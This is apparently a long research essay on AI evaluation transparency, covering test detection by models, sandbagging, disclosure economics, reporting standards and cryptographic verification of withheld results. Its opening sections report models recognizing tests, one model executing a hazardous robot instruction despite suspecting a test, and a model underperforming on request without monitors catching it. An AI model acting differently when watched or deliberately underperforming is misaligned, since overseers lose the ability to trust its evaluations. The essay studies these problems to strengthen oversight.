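A separate problem is that a model can detect from a task's style or setting that it is probably being tested. It could then behave better than usual or deliberately hide an ability.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, asked which was which, and scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

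Those figures show what models can do when someone asks. They don't show how often a model wonders about it unprompted, and the real conversations came from public sources that may not match any company's traffic. Researchers who look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning get very different rates depending on the test:

| Test | Model | Share in which the model voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|
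| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The same coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's deception and sabotage tests, highest effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| One alignment evaluation | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 9% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, single request | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, continuous control | Several, mostly DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% |

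The first three rows come from OpenAI's Astra card, the fourth from *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) and the last two from *SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models that control robots. All of these figures may be too low, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests and treats them as a lower bound for that reason.

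Researchers agree less about whether recognizing a test changes what models do. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But the study found no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, considered that refusing might be correct, and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as before. It also reports that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. Apollo Research didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way, because the model voiced suspicion so often and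 the testers had so little time.

Most of this research concerns how models choose to behave, but for dangerous capabilities the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, warned that a model might underperform by its own choice or on a person's instructions, and that models may recognize tests more often than researchers can measure. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. This finding does not show that Astra hid a capability in its real evaluations.

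Keeping test items private prevents a model from recognizing a particular question, but it does much less to prevent the model from recognizing a test by its style. Li and colleagues created new test conversations for their study, and the models still identified many of them as tests. More realistic tests would probably help more, and Anthropic is working on scenarios based on real internal transcripts.

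Models' ability to recognize tests is, if anything, a reason to publish more about their scores. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models can recognize a test alongside its results, so that readers know how much to trust a reassuring score. *The Evaluation Differential* goes further and proposes an audit that replaces the bare score with a narrower claim about the conditions in which it holds.

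Publishing a detailed description of a trap could make the test less useful for later models. OpenAI explains in its card that one test contains a planted server that a misbehaving model might attack. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how that trap was built, and a later model that had read the description in training might recognize the trap sooner. Testers could reasonably delay publishing such details, as they would with test items, while still reporting how often the model attacked the server.

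### Trade secrets and candour

Trade secrets lie mainly in how models are trained and how their capabilities are elicited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that disclosing training data helps evaluators infer what a model may have learned, but raises intellectual-property and security risks. Companies are also cautious about sharing information with governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which Google makes sharing evaluation results with authorities subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

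Companies can hardly claim that test scores in general are secret, because they advertise benchmark results when they launch a model. A low score on a dangerous-capability test might embarrass a company that sells to security teams, but that doesn't make the score a trade secret.

Much of what is missing from public results is too ordinary to be valuable to competitors. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the maximum length of an answer. In a comparison of results that both developers and outsiders reported, outsiders gave 16.6% of these details and developers gave none. The benchmarks were mostly general ones, and some settings might reveal a little about a company's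 methods. But outsiders published some of these details without apparent harm, which suggests that developers omit them more out of neglect or habit than for secrecy.

The worry that publicity discourages candid testing also applies to government testers. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that the British or American AI institute could damage the relationships it depends on if it shared detailed results without the developers' agreement. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received an unredacted version of the report and other materials from Anthropic. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have written a less frank report if it had expected to publish every word.

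The best-known system for confidential reporting is in aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports, so others can learn from a mistake without knowing who made it. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI evaluations, because there are so few leading developers that a report might be easy to trace even without the company's name. The NASA system also excludes accidents and crimes, so it isn't a precedent for keeping the most serious events secret.

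Bank supervision comes closer to separating a public layer of information from a confidential one. American supervisors keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly so that banks will be open with them and partly to avoid runs. Yet the Federal Reserve has published bank-by-bank stress-test results since 2009. A stress test estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession, so the results include unwelcome news. Publishing them hasn't ended confidential supervision.

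In at least one major case, candid but confidential supervision also failed to get problems fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't acted forcefully enough. Depositors couldn't see the supervisors' findings. Neither aviation nor banking is a controlled comparison, but both suggest that private discussions can coexist with public results.

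### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test directly whether publication helps attackers. They could give one group of volunteers a full model report and another a version with only the verdicts, then ask both groups to choose a model and get it to show a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability. If the group with the full report did no better, the case for withholding the extra detail would be considerably weaker. If it did much better, researchers could remove one type of detail at a time to find the cause. Companies could also check whether people caught misusing their models had relied on published results, though this would miss anyone who wasn't caught.

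Whether publication contaminates a test is easier to study than whether it helps attackers. A tester could write two matched sets of questions, publish one, and compare later models' scores on both. If scores rose only on the published set, the tester could measure how much publication had spoiled it.

The effect of publication on companies' candour would take longer to study. New disclosure rules offer a chance to see whether companies test less thoroughly once they have to publish. A drop in worrying findings wouldn't prove that they do, since the models might have become safer, but outside testers could rerun a sample of the evaluations and look for problems the company had missed. If companies started missing more problems after the rules took effect, that would support the argument for confidentiality, which now lacks such evidence.

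## How much outsiders learn from reports and from silence

When a developer withholds a result, how much the public loses depends on how informative published reports are and on what a careful reader can work out when a company publishes nothing. The loss may be large or close to zero, because a company can publish a score in a form that nobody outside can interpret.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

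McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological topics. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the report should contain | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The attacker and ability in question, what a given score would show, a sample question | To judge whether the test measures anything that matters |
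| Construction and grading | Number and format of questions, who wrote and graded the answers, how far graders agreed | To spot an easy format or unreliable marking |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, computing limits | To tell weak ability from weak testing |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, margins of error, results under other conditions | To tell a real difference from chance |
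| Baseline | Human scores and who the humans were, or another comparison | To know whether a score is high |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time allowed for analysis, disagreements | To follow the company from scores to decision |

A report earns one point for meeting a criterion in full, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. On elicitation, the minimum is a list of methods, such as how testers prompted the model and whether it could search the web. For full credit, the company must also give the limits on time or computation and, if possible, examples of the prompts.

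Some criteria are less demanding than they sound. A company that tested only an earlier version of its model can earn full credit by estimating how much the released version differs in ability, and the estimate can be a brief description in words. Google's statement in its Gemini 3 Pro report that the final model showed no material change might well meet this criterion.

The requirement to explain what a score would mean is more useful, because readers might otherwise give high and low scores equal weight. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a company registers in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice troubleshooting test would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, since picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping with a real experiment.

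A company loses no points for showing sensitive details to an independent body instead of publishing them, as long as its report confirms that the body saw each detail and the body's statement addresses each one. If the company kept a prompting method secret, for example, the body might state that the testers had followed good practice. A vague remark about working closely with the government wouldn't count.

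### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and the June version of Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that they picked companies that already published a fair amount, so their results show something close to the best practice of the time. Two of them scored most tests independently and the whole group settled disagreements, but only one did the first scoring for Gemini. They invited each company's safety team to object before finalizing the scores.

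OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google at most 5 of 19. A company that copied the best example of each item from the three reports would have met 16 of 23 at least in part, and eight of those in full. (The totals use 23 criteria instead of 28, possibly because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as human or automated grading.)

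Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory problems. Only Google gave margins of error, but it left out human scores, which the other two reported.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models and left out human scores, so readers could see that the model was improving but couldn't tell how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The experts had taken the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favors the model.

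In the o3 report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, so the single-answer format may have been too easy to show the difference. Outsiders had a way to explain the tie because OpenAI named the format it used.

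All three reports fell short on seven criteria. None contained a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Samples matter most for private tests. Anthropic said one set of 33 questions tested knowledge of biological weapons and of specific steps in making them, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to look up facts or plan a procedure.

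Reed and colleagues think that publishing one sample would do little to spoil a test. They also say a company could publish an indicative set of results that would have raised its risk rating. The company wouldn't have to bind itself to a formula, and could still change its mind as evidence came in.

Three reports from one season are a small sample, and the standard covers one type of test in one field. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

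### What the scorecards measure

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared more companies in less depth, scoring 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports did fairly well at describing what the testers evaluated (1.25 on average) and how they did it (1.15). They averaged only 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Most readers could not tell whether the testers had, for example, only three days and no access to a helpful-only model, which would make a finding of no serious risk mean much less.

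The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a sheet recording what eight developers disclosed about models from 2025.

| Area | Some testing disclosed | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI; Meta, without method or scope | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
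| Automated AI research | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |
| Scheming and misalignment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba |

A company in the last column may never have run the test, or may have run it and withheld the result. Entries in the middle column can give companies too much credit. The institute says Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card includes human and expert baselines in biology and chemistry, but Reed and colleagues found only comparisons with other Gemini models. They may have read different versions of the card or counted different things as a baseline.

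Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place overall in the previous edition (2025) to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Most companies did better on information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−. But that grade reflects things like publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), answering the institute's survey and supporting safety regulation, so a company could get a B+ without letting anyone check its biology results.

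In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored 12 companies on the promises in their safety frameworks rather than on their reports. In the later revision of its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, overall scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Scores for promises to share evaluation results vary far more, from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, under a policy it has since replaced, followed by OpenAI and Microsoft at 64% each. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it aimed to tell authorities about certain dangerous findings but didn't commit to publishing results. All 12 scored zero on commitments not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

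A company's practice can be better or worse than its promises. Google DeepMind published results for Gemini 3 Pro despite its weak commitment, while xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its results. Rankings therefore depend heavily on what the scorers count. SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, uses broader evidence and puts Google DeepMind ahead, at 20% to 5%.

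### Results before and after safeguards

A reader also needs to know whether the model had its safeguards on during a test, because results with and without them aren't interchangeable. Tests of a helpful-only model show what someone could do after a jailbreak, retraining or theft of the weights. How readily the model gives dangerous help has to be tested on the finished version.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that a weapon maker might send, kept the 39 requests that a safety filter classed as unsafe,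 and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests at least three times as often as o1, but someone who saw only the knowledge scores would think the two models equally risky to release. The compliance rates alone would make o1 look no more worrying than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief who stole o1's weights would get a considerably more knowledgeable model.

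Bowen and colleagues apply limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter version of their argument. Under these limits, OpenAI could safely offer o1 through a controlled service if it protected the weights, but GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards. The limits are arbitrary, and answering chemistry quiz questions is very different from making a weapon. GPT-4o's compliance rate is based on only 39 requests, so its margin of error is roughly 16 percentage points either way, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o and the other three models.

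Few companies reported both kinds of result at the time. OpenAI did for o1, but Anthropic reported only on "low-refusal" versions of its models, and Google only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. A company might say that one sound argument for safety is enough, so if a model can't do anything dangerous even without safeguards, there is no need to publish how often it refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the next model may be more capable, and people need to know beforehand whether the safeguards work. That is a stronger reason for the company to run the test than for the public to see the result, though a government preparing for the next model could also use the result. If the model is dangerous without its safeguards, readers need both results.

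Testers can also remove some safeguards and leave others in place. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 with its content filter off, the model outscored all the human experts on knowledge questions. But switching off that filter doesn't remove refusals trained into the model, so the score may not have come from a helpful-only model.

A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse requests, does not always show the worst case. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. The training that stops refusals may also damage the model's abilities. A company that publishes only the helpful-only score could therefore understate what its product can do.

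### What silence means

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed sellers who know how good their products are and can prove it if they choose. They showed that when buyers know this, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad quality. The best sellers prove their quality so that buyers won't mistake them for average ones. Buyers then think less of the sellers who stay silent, so the next-best sellers prove their quality too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this process unravelling.

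As an invented example, suppose a test gives each AI model a danger score of 10, 50 or 90, all equally likely. A developer can publish its model's true score or say nothing, and it wants outsiders to think the model is as safe as possible. Everyone knows that every developer has run the test.

1. If readers assumed that a silent developer had an average model, they would guess 50. A developer with a score of 10 does better by publishing.
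2. Only developers with 50 or 90 might now be silent, so readers guess 70. A developer with 50 publishes too.
3. Only developers with 90 are left, so readers treat silence as 90.

In 1985 Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, explained why some bad news stays hidden. Investors often don't know whether a manager has any news to disclose, and a manager who has none can't easily prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

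Suppose that six of 12 developers have no result, two have a danger score of 10, two have 50 and two have 90. Readers can't tell why a developer is silent. The developers with 10 and 50 still publish, which leaves eight silent. The six without results have an average danger of 50, since their models are as likely as any others to be safe or dangerous, and the other two have 90. Readers therefore assume that a silent developer's model scores the group's average, (6 × 50 + 2 × 90) ÷ 8 = 60. A developer with 50 is right to publish, because 50 looks better than 60. A developer with 90 stays silent and looks much safer than it is.

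The average of 60 doesn't show how many of the silent models are dangerous. On average, two of the six models without results would also have scored 90, so about four of the eight silent developers have a model in the most dangerous group.

Suppose every developer has to disclose whether it ran the test but can still withhold the score. Readers would again treat a withheld score as 90 and a model without a result as 50. The two developers with bad scores could no longer pass as untested, and the six without results would no longer look worse because of them. A list of completed tests can therefore be very informative even without scores, and it gives an attacker almost no help.

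The list would have to be specific. A company that discloses only that it "evaluated biological risks" could run five tests and publish the three with the most reassuring results. Readers would need the name and date of each test, the version of the model, and some assurance that the list was complete. Disclosure would also give developers a new reason not to test, because a developer that expected a high score, such as 90, would look better without a result. Disclosure therefore has to come with an expectation that developers will run certain tests.

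Silence is harder to interpret in practice than in the illustration. A company that sells to security teams may want to advertise a high cyber score. A company may also withhold a good result because the details are hazardous or because nobody has finished writing them up. A reader who assumed the worst about Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 would have been too pessimistic, since Google later reported that the model had reached no critical level. The same assumption about Grok 4 would have been closer to the truth, as xAI's late model card showed.

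People also tend to be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, one player could reveal a number to another and did better if the other guessed high. Players with low numbers often kept quiet, and their partners guessed too high. If people who read model reports make the same mistake, a developer with a bad result can gain from silence even when everyone knows it ran the test.

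### Would fuller reports change anything?

More detail is useful only if someone notices it and acts on it. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardized evaluation reports, calls for studies of how much work such reports take and how well readers understand them. Researchers could give biosecurity specialists different versions of one report, some with only the scores and others with everything STREAM specifies. They could plant mistakes in both, such as a human baseline from an easier test. If specialists with the fuller version found more of the mistakes, and their risk ratings came closer to those of reviewers with full access, the extra detail would be worth the effort. If they did no better, the case for relying on expert reviewers with full access would be stronger. Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards to present information differently to different types of reader,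 and the same kind of trial could test whether that helps.

Researchers could also review past corrections to model reports and record who found each mistake and which published detail revealed it. Published thresholds and results have already let outsiders notice something a company might have preferred them to miss. According to SaferAI, xAI's public draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's published results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final framework, released in August 2025, omitted those thresholds.

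To show that reports change decisions, researchers would need cases in which something in a report led a customer to restrict a model, a government to ask for more tests or a company to postpone a release. Answers to STREAM's question about how long the company had to interpret its results would help, because results it had only two days to interpret probably had little influence on the launch.

The economist Alan Mathios found some evidence of how buyers interpret missing information when he studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory in 1994. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, but most of the fattier ones did not. The fattest dressings lost market share after the law took effect, so shoppers had apparently not fully inferred from a missing label how fatty a dressing was. Shoppers can easily compare the fat content of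 two bottles, though, while few people could compare two virology scores without knowing the test format and how human experts had done.

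## Checking a withheld result without publishing it

Nutrition labels work partly because a laboratory can buy the bottle and test what is inside. A withheld evaluation result is harder to check, because outsiders have neither the report nor, in many cases, the version of the model it describes. Cryptography and secure hardware can still establish some facts about hidden data. How much they help with a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on what an outsider wants to know:

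1. Did the developer fix the report at the time it claims?
2. Did it test this model?
3. Is the score correct?
4. Did it report all the tests it ran?

Confirming that a withheld result is accurate doesn't establish which version of the model was tested or whether the developer picked the result from several. Google's weapons results for Gemini 3 Pro may have been accurate, but most came from an earlier version of the model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a leading AI company that tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and then published the top scorer. The published score could have been correct and still misleading. With dangerous capabilities, a developer would be tempted to report the lowest of several scores instead.

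### Fixing a report in place

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can use this to commit itself to a report that it doesn't want to publish:

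1. On release day, the developer finishes the report and generates a long random number.
2. It hashes the report and the number together, and publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't later edit, such as a public log that only accepts additions.
3. It keeps the report and the random number private.
4. Months later, it gives both to a reviewer.
5. The reviewer hashes them and compares the result with the published fingerprint.

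The random number prevents guessing. If the developer hashed only a whole-number score between 0 and 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched the published hash. The same method would work on a long report if everything except the score were predictable.

If the fingerprints match, the reviewer knows that the developer had the report when it published the fingerprint and hasn't changed it since. That would have been useful in 2025, when Kevin Bankston suspected that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its safety tests. If Google had published a fingerprint of its results in March, it could have answered him by showing the matching report to someone he trusted.

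A matching fingerprint does not show that the report is true. The developer can invent scores or leave out tests before it computes the fingerprint. It can also publish the fingerprints of two reports, one reassuring and one alarming, and later release whichever suits it. Printing a single fingerprint in the model report, next to the model's name and version, would make this much harder. The developer could still refuse to release the withheld report, but the public would at least know to ask for it.

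With a single fingerprint, the developer has to show a reviewer the whole report or nothing. A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal one result at a time. Suppose there are four results, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one with its own random number, which gives four fingerprints. It then hashes the fingerprints of A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes those two new fingerprints together. It publishes only this last fingerprint, called the root.

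To open C, the developer hands over C, its random number, the fingerprint of D, and the joint fingerprint of A and B. The reviewer can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one without learning anything about the other three results. Opening one result in a tree of 1,000 takes only about ten extra fingerprints. A developer could, for example, show a single finding to the companies that screen DNA orders and keep the rest of its biology results secret.

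### Re-running a random sample

Once the developer can no longer change its results, a reviewer with access to the model can pick some at random and rerun those tests. The developer can't know which results the reviewer will pick, so it can't alter only those.

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the results is false. Each check then has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true result, and the chance that *k* checks all do so is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false result is therefore about

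1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the results are false, a reviewer who checks 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. If only 1% are false, that chance falls to 45%, and the reviewer would need to check 299 results to reach 95%.

A lie big enough to change a verdict is often easier to catch than these figures suggest. Consider a hypothetical test with 100 questions and a danger threshold of 60 correct answers. If a model got 65 and the developer reported 40, the developer must have falsified at least 25 answers, and ten random checks would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But if the model got 61 and the developer reported 59, only two answers need to be false, and ten checks would find at least one only 19% of the time. Reviewers should therefore check more answers when a score falls just short of a threshold. They should always check any single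 result that determines the verdict, such as a successful attack on a hardened target.

The reviewer has to choose the sample, and only after the developer has committed to its results. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal for proving that a company really ran the AI model it advertises, has no live reviewer. A formula picks the sample from the commitment, so a cheating provider could keep making new commitments until it got a sample that missed its errors. Keeping its chance of success below about one in a trillion, even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, takes 315 checks if it gets half of the computation wrong and 2,073 if it gets a tenth wrong. With a live reviewer and only one attempt, five checks would have a 97% chance of catching a provider that gets half of the computation wrong.

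Checking is harder because language models don't always give the same answer twice. If a model gets a question right in 80% of its attempts, there is a 32% chance that one of two attempts will be right and the other wrong, even when both are reported honestly. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of cheating, so a reviewer has to run each sampled question several times and compare success rates. The reviewer will still miss some false results. If it recognizes only half of the false results it checks, the chance of catching at least one with 60 checks falls from 95% to about 78%, and getting back to 95% takes 119 checks.

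Making the model always choose its most likely next word reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that the exact numbers a model computes depend on which GPU program runs it, how many requests it processes together, and the order in which the chip adds numbers. A tiny difference can change one word, and that changes the words after it. A reviewer can avoid some of this variation by using the developer's hardware and settings. Checking the grading is simpler, at least for multiple-choice questions, because a reviewer with the model's saved answers can mark them again and should get exactly the same score.

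Long tests are hard to repeat, so before a launch a reviewer would struggle to re-run dozens of attempts like GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data they used. For an AI evaluation, the private data is mainly the model's weights.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general system for this. It converts the model into a circuit, a long list of arithmetic steps that a proof can cover. The developer then runs the model on the test questions in the normal way and generates a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the answers. The developer either publishes these proofs or makes one more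 proof that covers only the overall score and keeps the individual answers private.

Customers can also use the hash to check whether a company is still serving the model it tested, by challenging the company to prove that a particular reply came from weights with the same hash. Occasional random challenges require far less computation than proving every reply.

In 2024 the system was much too slow for any model that could be dangerous. The largest language model South and colleagues tried had 250,000 parameters. Proving one inference took about 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte key. The model needs a separate inference for each token (a word or piece of a word), so even a short answer takes many proofs.

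Proofs now require far less computation. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, released a research prototype called FlashProve. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. A checker needs no GPU and can verify a proof in about 17 seconds.

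| System | Model | Parameters | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 46 minutes per inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes, but not the architecture |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No |
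| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds of GPU time per proof | Intended, but part of the security argument is still open |

The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model, but it hasn't published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels its benchmarks alpha results.

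Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. FlashProve takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software for the same work, and Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own engine. Proving a short question-and-answer test is still affordable. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proving a 100-question test on a model of that size would cost less than $7.

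Compatibility is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve and Sable both generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary floating-point results vary, which also makes re-running difficult. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies Llama 4 Maverick had generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A developer therefore can't generate exact proofs for its existing results. It would have to run the evaluation again on the whole-number version, which differs slightly from the model it sells.

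The difference in ability may be small. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored 1.4 and 1.6 points below the originals on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The gap between good and bad prompting can be much larger. But even a small difference could matter for a model just below a threshold.

Song is trying to avoid the problem by proving that randomly chosen pieces of the ordinary floating-point computation are correct, within a margin for rounding. But at the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every reply and still pass. Stricter settings need more checks, and so far Song's full proofs cover only small models.

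*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also describes a way to check random pieces. A record of the model's internal calculations is put in a Merkle tree, and randomly chosen paths through it are opened. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing to the record took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with an earlier system took 388 seconds. But each check reveals some of the weights to the checker, so a company with a secret model would want to limit who can request one.

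Sable has a similar leak. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of a closed model's weights, and recommends the current version for auditors and models whose weights are already public.

None of these systems is ready for the most alarming kinds of test. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and the longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384. An attack as long as Astra's on the browser produces far more text. Much of the evidence also comes from the browser and other tools, not the model. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of outside tools from what FlashProve-Next proves, so that system could show that a model wrote a certain exploit but not that the exploit worked.

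If a test is private, a proof that a model scored 40 on it means little unless someone trustworthy has read the questions. South and colleagues call such results "information-free in a vacuum" and suggest publishing a hash of the question set, which would at least let readers compare two models on the same hidden test.

Helpful-only models also complicate verification, because their weights, and therefore their hashes, differ from the released model's. A proof could establish that a particular set of weights got the score, but not that those weights fairly represent the released model without its refusals. The developer would also have to prove how it made one model from the other.

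### Secure enclaves

With a secure enclave, people trust a chip instead of a mathematical proof. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. It also hashes the software running inside and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check that signature to learn which program is running, a process called attestation. A developer can then load its weights and an evaluator its questions without either having to show them to the other.

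Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The auditor loads them into the enclave in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
4. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test, and the statement goes into a public log.
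5. Later, another enclave serves the model to users. It refuses to load weights with a different hash, and it gives each user evidence that a reply came from the model that got the published result.

If the chip and software work as intended, this shows when the result existed, which weights produced it and that nobody altered the score. It also keeps the test questions hidden from the developer, who might otherwise train on them.

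The first prototype was slow. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the enclaves they used didn't support GPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Compression and other changes to the set-up also lowered the model's MMLU score, from 58.9% on the GPU to 51.4% in the enclave. A dangerous-capability test run this way would measure a weaker copy of the model and give a lower score.

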